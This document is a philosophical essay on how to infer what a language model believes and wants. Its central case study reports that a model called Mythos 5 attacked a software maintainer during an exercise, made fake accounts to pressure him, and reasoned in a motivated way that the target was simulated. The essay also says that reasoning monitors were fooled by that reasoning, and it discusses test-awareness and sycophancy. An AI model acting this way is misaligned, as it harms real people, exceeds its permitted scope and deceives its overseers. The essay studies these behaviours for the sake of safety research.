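In these replays, what Mythos 5 says and what it does suggest different beliefs. When questioned, it says that the attack would harm a real person, which is its stated belief. If we assume that it wants to solve the exercise without hurting anyone, its actions make sense only if it believes the maintainer is simulated, so that is its enacted belief. Because we inferred the enacted belief by assuming that Mythos 5 cares about harm, that belief is not evidence that it does.

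Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models are asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### What Mythos 5 wanted, on three different beliefs

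We can put a rough limit on how much a model that attacks cares about harm. Suppose that finishing the exercise is worth 1 to it, that harming a real person costs it *c*, and that it gives the target a probability *r* of being real. If the attack is sure to succeed and stopping is worth 0, attacking has an expected utility of

1 − *rc*

A model that chooses sensibly will attack only if *c* is less than 1/*r*. In one follow-up exchange about its incident, Mythos 5 told Anthropic that there was a 5% chance its target was real. If it believed that figure, the attack implies only that *c* is below 20, so the model might care far more about avoiding harm than about finishing. If its real estimate was 95%, *c* must be below about 1.05. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead despite the 5% chance, it lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, which would raise the limit on *c* to between 50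 and 100.

A third possibility is that the model's decision didn't depend on whether it thought the target was real. In that case, *r* played no part in the decision, and the attack puts no limit on *c*. The three possibilities predict different results when researchers supply new information.

| Belief behind the attack | Desire the attack suggests | Effect of learning that the target is real |
|---|---|---|
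| The target is simulated | To finish the exercise, perhaps with a strong desire to avoid harm | It stops, if it wants to avoid harm |
| The target is real | To finish the exercise even if someone is harmed | It continues |
| None about whether the target is real | To finish the exercise, with any concern about harm playing no part | It continues unless something makes the question matter |

AISI's replays are evidence against the view that Mythos 5 both sincerely believed it was in a simulation and strongly wanted to avoid harm, since the clarifications didn't stop the attack. One could reply that Mythos 5 stopped believing the clarifications. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned it after every turn of the runs with 16 clarifications, and as the task went on, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated.

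Anthropic's replays are evidence that Mythos 5 was not completely indifferent to whether its targets were real. When a single line stated unambiguously that a system was live on the public internet, the model stopped attacking by the original route in every run, and in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A completely indifferent model would have had no reason to change its behavior.

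At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, weaker hints raised the proportion of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as it had without the hints. Anthropic also found five places in the original incident where Mythos 5 responded to signs that the target was real by noting that its next step would work either way, although none of these steps was harmful. This fits the third possibility best, at least until something forces the model to consider whether the target is real.

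Timing may partly explain why one line worked for Anthropic when 16 clarifications failed for AISI. Anthropic put the line in the latest output the model had seen, while AISI put its clarifications in a summary of earlier work. In a separate test, a reminder of the exercise's scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% if three turns had passed. The two incidents also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

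A person can have a belief without using it. Someone absorbed in her work may know that it is her sister's birthday and still forget to call. If we ask her what day it is, she will tell us, but her answer doesn't show that she had the birthday in mind and chose to ignore it. Likewise, if we ask Mythos 5 whether its attack would hurt anyone, it may make an assessment that it had not made while working.

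That wouldn't excuse the model entirely. On the action-based theory, a person who strongly wants to avoid hurting anyone is disposed to check when there are signs that she might. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real. That is evidence that any desire it had to avoid harm was weak, whichever belief we attribute to the model.

### Evidence from inside the model

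For the September assessment, Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's activations with two tools other than the truth probes described earlier. A *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a particular word. A *natural language autoencoder* generates a paragraph of English meant to describe activations.

The template lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences. Mythos 5 called the environment simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions, and the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that it was real during 44 of them (19%). In one case, the reasoning mentioned a "simulated internet" while the description indicated that the network was real.

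If these readings are right, Mythos 5 sometimes represented its targets as real while writing that they were not. But Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and for the other 190 actions it gave no sign that the model represented the targets as real. To interpret the 19%, we would also need to know how often the autoencoder produces the same kind of description when a model really is in a simulation.

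The autoencoder also described some of Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations. It did so reliably for 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. Anthropic points out that there may be a more innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument for carrying on, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

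AISI's investigation relied on the models' behaviour, their written reasoning and their answers to questions. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning and answers come from the models under investigation, and that it is unclear how to verify them.

### When the desire shapes the belief

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real developers do. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, and every one supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the mistakes were random, some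 would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion.

This creates a problem for anyone who infers a desire by holding a belief fixed. Suppose a man who wants to drive home from a party persuades himself that he has had two drinks when he has had five. His driving looks innocent given that belief, but he holds the belief because he wants to drive. If we use it to interpret his behaviour, we excuse him because of the desire that should worry us. Similarly, a sincere belief that the maintainer was simulated would be little evidence in Mythos 5's favour if the belief arose because it allowed the task to continue.

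The source of the bias is uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whichever conclusion helps them finish a task. Anthropic found biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it did not become more frequent as training went on. Adding exercises designed to teach better conduct reduced the bias on a separate test.

### Whom Mythos 5 might have wanted to mislead

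Motivated reasoning need only fool the reasoner, so it doesn't require a desire to mislead others, though it can still mislead them. Anthropic ran monitors designed to catch reckless behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. To conclude that the model wanted to mislead its overseers, we would need evidence that it wrote the reasoning to convince them.

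Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when asked in a private note that operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. However, Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence and no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

The fake accounts in the AISI incident are stronger evidence. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's conduct severely overreaching and dishonest. Mythos 5 had made the accounts itself, so it had strong reason to represent them internally as fake. The accounts could add pressure only if the maintainer took them for separate people, which suggests that the model chose this tactic for its effect on the maintainer's beliefs.

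The model may have wanted to mislead the maintainer even if it thought it was in a simulation. If it believed the maintainer was a real person, it apparently wanted to mislead a person. It sometimes inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent, which can also be misled, at least in Thormann's undemanding sense. There would have been nobody to mislead only if the model took the maintainer for a scripted part of the exercise, with no beliefs. In each case the deception was probably a means of finishing the task.

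The model might instead have reproduced a familiar pattern of manipulation without representing what the maintainer would believe. Researchers could test this in a simulation by telling the model that the maintainer already knows who controls the accounts. It should then stop using the accounts if it wanted to mislead the maintainer, but might carry on if it was only following a pattern.

### Newer models and the belief that they are being tested

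Later models behave better in simulated versions of these incidents, but here too, the desire we attribute to a model depends on whether it believes the situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But the later Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs.

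A model that holds back because it doesn't want to harm anyone should also hold back when it thinks nobody is testing it, but one that holds back to pass the test might not. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

A model can also hold back because it lacks the opportunity to act. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios, but its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. GPT-6 Astra tried in 32% of runs and stated in 89% that its tools were returning made-up results. The results were in fact made up, so its attacks are weak evidence that it would accept harm to a real person, though they still went beyond what its instructions allowed.

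## Which belief a desire should be measured against

Mythos 5's attack suggested a different desire depending on which of three beliefs we measured it against, and a chatbot that says "Sydney" raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Our earlier calculations favoured the probed belief as the input because it could stay fixed while the chatbot's answers changed. That stability is convenient, but it doesn't establish that the probed belief led to the answer.

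The belief that a person would sincerely avow is sometimes the wrong one to use when working out what they want. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) describes Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. On each of the next two days, he drives towards the bridge as usual. If we had asked him at breakfast, he would have told us that the bridge was closed. Ben wants to get to work and is driving as if the bridge were open, but if we interpreted his driving using the belief he would have avowed, he would seem to want to be late.

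We could measure a language model's desire against the model's internal belief, the belief it expresses, a premise it accepts for the task, whichever belief is active in that task, or the belief of a character it is playing.

### The internal belief

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. In the Sydney exchange, the obvious candidate for that state is the one a good truth probe detects, which represents Canberra as the capital.

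Measuring desires against internal beliefs makes sense of erratic answers. Suppose a chatbot tells one user that the capital of Australia is Sydney and another that it is Canberra. If it represents Canberra as the capital throughout, it has a view and sometimes misreports it, even though its answers may suggest it has none. This is why Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that unstable outputs may be evidence of lying rather than a lack of beliefs.

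However, a model's internal representations can be unstable too. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a truth probe on Gemma 3 27B with questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers, the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the probe's readings also reversed. They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training, so that the probe couldn't succeed just by tracking the answer the model was supposed to give.

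The researchers next replayed a conversation about the model's own consciousness that another model had produced. The improved probe's readings stayed roughly the same for general questions but reversed for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the taste of salt.) The same thing happened with questions about chakras after a conversation in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model took.

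An internal state that changes whenever the model changes sides can't be the fixed belief against which we measure a desire. A representationalist could reply that the model's representation of Australia's capital may stay the same, because that topic is more like basic science than like machine consciousness. The readings also changed very little after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, so a falsehood in the conversation isn't always enough to reverse them. But researchers would still have to check whether a user's insistence could reverse them.

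Even a stable belief may be inactive. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish what a model stores in its weights from what it activates in response to a prompt, and compare this to the difference between the beliefs a person has and those she currently has in mind. A truth probe reads only activations, so it could miss a stored belief that played no part in the conversation, like Ben's memory of the email while he is driving.

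### The expressed belief

Suppose a brain scan indicated that a man believed the ice on a pond was dangerously thin, but he walked out to the middle and called his children over. We would doubt the scan. A state that affects nothing an agent says or does is hardly a belief, which is why many philosophers define belief by its effects on behaviour. Schwitzgebel quotes Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that someone who believes the ice is thin readily says so, but also skates warily and warns other people.

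A model's words and actions may conflict with each other as well as with a probe's reading. Marley-Payne argues in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* that when speech and action conflict, we must choose which one determines what someone believes, and opposes choosing speech. On this view, a chatbot that says Australia's capital is Sydney but books a flight to Canberra believes that the capital is Canberra.

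As we saw with the car dealer, if we infer a speaker's belief from the assertion we want to explain, every liar counts as sincere. Defenders of the expressed belief can avoid this by looking at everything else the speaker does and treating the lie as an exception. Schwitzgebel discusses someone who believes that the ice is thin but doesn't warn the other skaters because he would enjoy watching them fall in. His silence is no evidence against the belief. But such excuses must have limits, or we could attribute any belief to anyone.

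Applied this broadly, the behavioural view usually gives the same result as a good probe. If a chatbot names Canberra as Australia's capital in hundreds of other conversations and books flights there, we can still say it believes this even if it agrees with one mistaken user. The two approaches conflict when a probe detects a belief that none of the model's other behaviour supports. That is usually a reason to distrust the probe, but we would also expect it from a model that hid the belief from everyone.

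### The premise it accepts

A careful gun owner treats every gun as loaded, even one she emptied a minute ago. She believes it is empty, but her handling of it makes more sense if we start from the premise that it is loaded. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992), he argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another, and that acceptance differs from belief, supposition and pretence.

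In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes people as accepting sentences as premises in conscious reasoning. For example, someone who accepts that she should avoid monosodium glutamate, and that certain crackers contain it, will conclude that she shouldn't eat them. Models that write out their reasoning might do something similar. Perhaps Mythos 5 accepted that its targets were simulated because the exercise would otherwise have had to stop. In the Sydney exchange, the chatbot might accept the user's claim for the sake of the conversation, as a tutor might work through a student's wrong assumption to see where it leads.

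It is hard to tell whether a model believes something or only accepts it. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current probes can't do this. Like beliefs, acceptances influence what an agent does, can occur across many subjects and have to be fairly coherent, so they could satisfy much of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by what makes them change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with the practical stakes. A probe trained only to match statements with the labels "true" and "false" doesn't test for either pattern.

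Researchers could test for these patterns by taking the same probe's readings in several conversations. In one, the user might say that being contradicted would ruin their day, which changes the stakes but provides no evidence about Australia. In another, the user might paste in a page from an atlas. The reading for "Sydney is the capital" would look more like an acceptance if it changed only in the first conversation, and more like a belief if it changed only in the second. Probes could be part of the study of behaviour across many contexts that Friedman and Duede want, though Friedman and Duede warn that designing a suitable dataset would itself take real research.

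Even if we knew what a model accepted, we wouldn't know whether it wanted to mislead anyone. A tutor who accepts a student's mistake as a premise may intend to point it out at the end of the lesson or to let him leave believing it. Whether she wants to mislead him depends on what she believes and what she wants him to believe.

### The belief active in the task

If beliefs are fragmented, one of Ben's beliefs about the bridge can guide his conversation while another guides his driving, so we don't have to suppose that he is insincere at breakfast or has a strange desire in the car. Friedman and Duede attribute this approach to Elga and Rayo (2021). Schwitzgebel describes two similar views. Darrell Rowbottom thinks people in such cases shift between believing something and believing the opposite, while Brie Gertler thinks they believe both at once.

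Some evidence suggests that models might be fragmented. Poulis and colleagues found truth directions in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. After Pandey intervened on Gemma-2-2B, the model corrected fewer users but was no worse at judging statements, so perhaps the information it used to judge statements was not fully available when it replied to users.

But we could explain away any lie this way. We could say that the car dealer believes one thing about the brakes when he talks to his mechanic and another when he talks to the buyer, so he is honest with both. A defender of fragmentation can answer that liars use the truth while they are lying. The dealer steers the buyer away from the mechanic, which he would have no reason to do if his only active belief in the showroom were that the brakes worked.

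We could look for similar signs in a chatbot by asking, later in the same conversation, how long it takes to fly from Sydney to the capital. If it gives the flight time to Canberra, it can still use the correct information in that conversation. If it says no flight is needed, we have weaker evidence of a separate belief, because a careful liar would say the same. Probes may not resolve the question. Friedman and Duede find it hard to see how probes would reveal fragmented beliefs, since we have to know which belief each context brings out.

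### The belief of the character

A chatbot's beliefs may not belong to the underlying model. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) attribute the chatbot's apparent beliefs and aims to a character it is playing. They describe the model, together with the software that picks its tokens, as a "simulator" with no beliefs or goals of its own.

The simulator doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and his co-authors compare this to a chatbot that plays twenty questions by giving answers that fit its earlier ones, without choosing an object. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different one. Likewise, when a chatbot has just said "Sydney", the conversation so far may fit both an ignorant assistant who wants to inform the user and a flattering one who knows better.

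Lampinen and colleagues similarly think the readings switched during the argument about consciousness because the model was playing each side in turn, not because its knowledge or beliefs had changed.

Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that pretending can still do harm. A user who sends money to a swindler loses it even if the swindler was only a character. They write mainly about models without fine-tuning, and say that fine-tuning may blur the distinction between simulator and character. Developers fine-tune chatbots to play much the same assistant in every conversation. If that assistant reliably acts to bring something about, the action-based theory gives little reason to say that the desire belongs only to a character.

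The view would be more useful if we could tell which character a model was playing, and Shanahan and his co-authors suggest some tests. When we regenerate the model's answers, they should vary widely if it is making things up, but stay much the same if it is playing a sincere but misinformed character. A deceptive character's answers might also be stable in one conversation, but should change with what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age or mileage, whichever the buyer didn't know.

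This last test wouldn't help much with sycophancy. If a user already knows that Canberra is the capital, a flatterer and a careful deceiver would both say that it is. To tell them apart, we would need users whose opinions differ from what they can check.

Frankish reaches a more sceptical view of desire without appealing to characters. Frankish attributes many beliefs to chatbots, because doing so helps us predict what they will say. For instance, ChatGPT said that the novelist Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and its answers about where the bride was that day were consistent with this. But Frankish thinks ChatGPT had only one basic desire, to play a "chat game" of producing suitable replies. A chatbot has no needs that would give it a reason to inform or warn anyone, so it wouldn't want to mislead anyone either.

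Frankish attributes richer desires to people because their speech fits into a much wider pattern of other behaviour. That clearly distinguished people from chatbots in 2024, but the difference is less clear for models that book flights or, like Mythos 5, create fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Those models might still have no needs, but we can no longer predict everything they do by assuming they will produce suitable replies.

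There is also some evidence that what a model knows can be separate from the role it plays. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested four models on lies in which the model denies knowing an answer that it knows. They looked for a "knowledge direction" by placing the same denials after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then comparing the average activations. They looked for "persona directions" by comparing the model playing deceptive characters with the same model playing honest ones.

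They then compared lies with honest denials that used the same words. The knowledge direction separated them on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. The persona directions mainly tracked wording, and on most models they did little better than random directions when the wording was the same. The knowledge direction may not measure only knowledge, because the two sets of questions differed in topic and form.

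If a model can play an ignorant character while knowing the answer, measuring its desires only against the character's belief would miss some cases where the model wants to deceive. Al Zami and colleagues mention a concern, raised by Marks and others, that a model could deceive people by switching to such a character, without any character ever lying. An actor who pretended to be new to the area so that he could send a tourist the wrong way would still want to mislead the tourist.

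### Juliet and the glass walkway

Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of term, and she is more surprised when a black student writes an excellent essay than when a white student does. She shows the same bias when hiring. Suppose she rejects the most capable applicant for office manager, who is black. If we explain her choice by the belief she defends in seminars, she seems to want something other than the most capable manager, perhaps a white colleague. If we explain it by the biased assumption that shaped her judgement, she may want the most capable manager and have misjudged who that is.

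Philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler go by her considered judgement, while David Hunter goes by her conduct. Schwitzgebel thinks neither answer is quite right, because she has only some of the dispositions of someone who believes in equality. We can say she believes in equality if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but a black student deciding whether to take her class has good reason to say she doesn't.

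This suggests choosing the belief to suit the act we want to explain. *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias* describes a similar case in which Jo might have a biased belief that guides her unreflective behaviour and an unbiased one that guides her planned actions. We would use Juliet's belief in equality when explaining her seminar arguments, and her biased assumption when explaining her hiring decision, unless we found that she had consciously preferred a white colleague.

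Other cases provide no suitable belief. In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) discusses visitors to a glass-floored walkway about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. A newspaper described one woman who gripped the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other. She presumably believed the walkway would hold, or she would hardly have stepped onto it. If we inferred from her grip that she believed it was about to break, we would have to conclude that she had wanted to risk her life.

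According to Gendler, the sight of the drop triggered a package of associated images, feelings and responses, which she calls an "alief". Unlike a belief, an alief doesn't need to combine with a desire to produce behaviour. She gives the milder example of setting her watch five minutes fast. She knows it is really 9:40, but seeing 9:45 on the dial still makes her hurry.

Gendler contrasts these cases with a card player who pretends to have a bad hand. His behaviour also conflicts with his belief, but he controls it deliberately and aims it at someone else. If a chatbot's agreement is more like the woman's grip than the card player's act, we won't find a desire by using any of our five candidates, because no desire produced the behaviour.

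### An instructed lie and a sycophantic answer

Suppose a system prompt tells a chatbot to answer every question falsely. A user asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the chatbot says no. The table compares this lie with the original Sydney exchange, where the chatbot agrees with a mistaken user. The expressed belief has two rows because the chatbot's words and actions can support different beliefs.

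| Belief we use | Instructed lie | Sycophantic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Canberra is the capital, so it wants to give a false answer | Canberra is the capital, so it probably wants to agree and might want to mislead |
| Stated | Canberra isn't the capital, so it seems to want to inform the user | Sydney is the capital, so it may want to inform or to agree |
| Enacted | Canberra is the capital, if its goal is to obey the prompt | No belief about the capital, if its goal is to agree |
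| Accepted | Canberra isn't the capital, but only after it has worked out that this is false | Sydney is the capital, for the sake of the conversation |
| Active in the task | Canberra is the capital, so it wants to give a false answer | Either city, depending on whether the correct information reaches the reply |
| The character's | Canberra is the capital, whether the character is a liar or playing a game | Canberra if the character is a flatterer, Sydney if it is ignorant |

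The candidate beliefs mostly agree when the chatbot is instructed to lie, because a model needs to know the right answers to get every question wrong. If we used the stated belief, we would have to say the chatbot ignored its prompt and was sincerely mistaken about every question. The choice of belief matters more for sycophancy, where the chatbot can simply repeat the user's answer.

### Choosing the belief by intervention

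Whatever guided Ben at the wheel is more relevant to his driving than what he tells us at breakfast. So, as a general rule, we could infer a desire from an act by using whichever state helped produce the act. With a language model, researchers can look for that state by intervening just before the model answers.

The rule selects the model's representation of the truth for the instructed lie, but for the sycophantic answer it may select a belief about the user rather than about Australia. The signal of error that Pandey found usually worked against agreement, so a representation of the user's opinion probably helped to produce the agreement. The belief input would then be that the user thinks Sydney is the capital, which suggests a desire to agree.

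As it stands, the rule leaves out relevant beliefs. Someone who eats a third slice of cake may believe it will make her ill. That belief didn't help produce the act, but we can use it to judge how much she wanted the cake. We should therefore also include beliefs that gave the person a reason not to act.

Suppose a chatbot gives a weight of *w* to informing the user and 1 − *w* to agreeing, is 95% confident in Canberra, and always chooses the better option. "Sydney" then has an expected utility of 0.05*w* + (1 − *w*), and "Canberra" has 0.95*w*. The chatbot says "Sydney" only if

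0.05*w* + (1 − *w*) > 0.95*w*

which means that *w* is below about 0.53. Its agreement shows that it doesn't care much more about informing than about agreeing. As with Mythos 5, we can't set this limit if the belief never affected the decision.

Researchers should also test a state's influence at the point where the model is about to act, rather than rely on its effect earlier in the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention could change a model's answers in opposite directions at different points in a conversation. They intervened on different tokens from the ones their truth probe read, so this result doesn't show whether the truth readings themselves influenced the answers.

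### Does the rule escape the circle?

An intervention can identify a cause of the model's answer without showing whether that cause is a belief. For instance, the attention heads that seemed to carry the instruction to lie affected the answer, but they carried something more like a desire than a belief.

To distinguish the two, we need to know what each state represents. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write that most theories of representation require a state to carry information about something and the system to use that information. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong. If flies and bees both trigger a state in a frog's brain, we can call the frog's response to a bee a mistake only if the state has the function of detecting flies. Otherwise the state might just mean "fly or bee". Training could give a language model's states such functions.

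They also describe a way to test whether an error comes from a mistaken representation. If a model uses a plural verb with a singular subject, researchers can check whether it represents the subject as plural and, if so, correct the representation and see whether the verb changes. We could do the same in the Sydney exchange. If the chatbot is sincerely mistaken, it should represent Sydney as the capital, and correcting this should make it say "Canberra". If it already represents Canberra as the capital, it has no mistaken representation to correct.

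Nothing so far requires us to know what the chatbot wants, but the rule fails in the glass walkway case. The sight of the drop carries information and causes the woman to grip the side, so under the rule it would count as her belief. *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility* raises a related problem, because it treats implicit attitudes as states that represent things but are not beliefs. To exclude such states, we have to require that a belief combine with desires to guide behaviour, which means we are again defining belief and desire in terms of each other.

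The circle is less of a problem here than when we had only behaviour as evidence, because researchers can change one part at a time. They could tell the chatbot that its job is to catch mistakes, while leaving its representation of the user's opinion unchanged. If it starts correcting the user, its use of that representation seems to depend on what it is trying to do. If it keeps agreeing, the agreement may just be a reflex. Thormann's requirement that g-beliefs and g-desires combine flexibly calls for the same kind of test.

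This approach identifies a belief and a desire together, so it doesn't give us a belief completely independent of the desire. We still have to assume that the chatbot tends to choose actions that serve its desires.

### When several states contribute

Most acts depend on several beliefs, which is usually not a problem because we can include them all when we infer what the model wants. For example, a chatbot's answer might depend on both its belief about a country's capital and its belief about what the user thinks.

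Sometimes one state acts as a backup for another. Suppose a chatbot outputs "Sydney" 90% of the time. The rate stays there when researchers silence either of two states alone, but falls to 10% when they silence both. If they had silenced only one state at a time, they would have concluded that neither mattered. Pandey suspected this kind of redundancy in the largest models.

The case is harder when two states conflict about the same subject. We can sometimes match each state to a different part of the act. A visitor may walk onto the glass because she believes it is safe, but walk slowly because of the drop beneath her. Similarly, if a chatbot says "Yes, it's Sydney, but you may want to double-check," its representation of the user's opinion might explain the agreement, while its own representation of Canberra might explain the warning. Researchers could test this by changing each representation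 separately and seeing which part of the reply changes.

We can't always divide an act in this way. Juliet sometimes tries to correct for her bias by interpreting black students' comments especially generously. Her grade for an essay might reflect both her bias and her attempt to overcome it, with no part of the grade attributable to just one of them. Here, Schwitzgebel would have us describe her dispositions in detail instead of choosing one belief to attribute to her.

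When we can't choose between two beliefs, we can check which conclusions hold under both. In the original calculation for the Sydney exchange, a desire to agree was equally probable under the probed and stated beliefs, but the probability of a desire to mislead was 0.49 under the probed belief and 0.01 under the stated one. If both representations affected the answer and we couldn't separate their contributions, we should report the range from 0.01 to 0.49. A single figure of 0.25, obtained by treating the chatbot as 50% confident in each city, would misrepresent two conflicting representations as uncertainty.

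The car dealer's belief that the brakes are faulty doesn't affect what he tells the buyer, so our rule leaves it out. We can still use the rule to conclude that he wants the buyer to believe the brakes work, but we can't call this a desire to mislead without taking into account his belief that they're faulty.

To identify a desire to mislead, we therefore have to ask two questions about belief. The first is which beliefs influenced the assertion, because we need this to work out what claim the speaker wants the listener to believe. The second is whether the speaker believes that claim is false, even if this belief had no influence on the assertion. A good truth probe can help answer the second question, and so can what the dealer told his mechanic last week.
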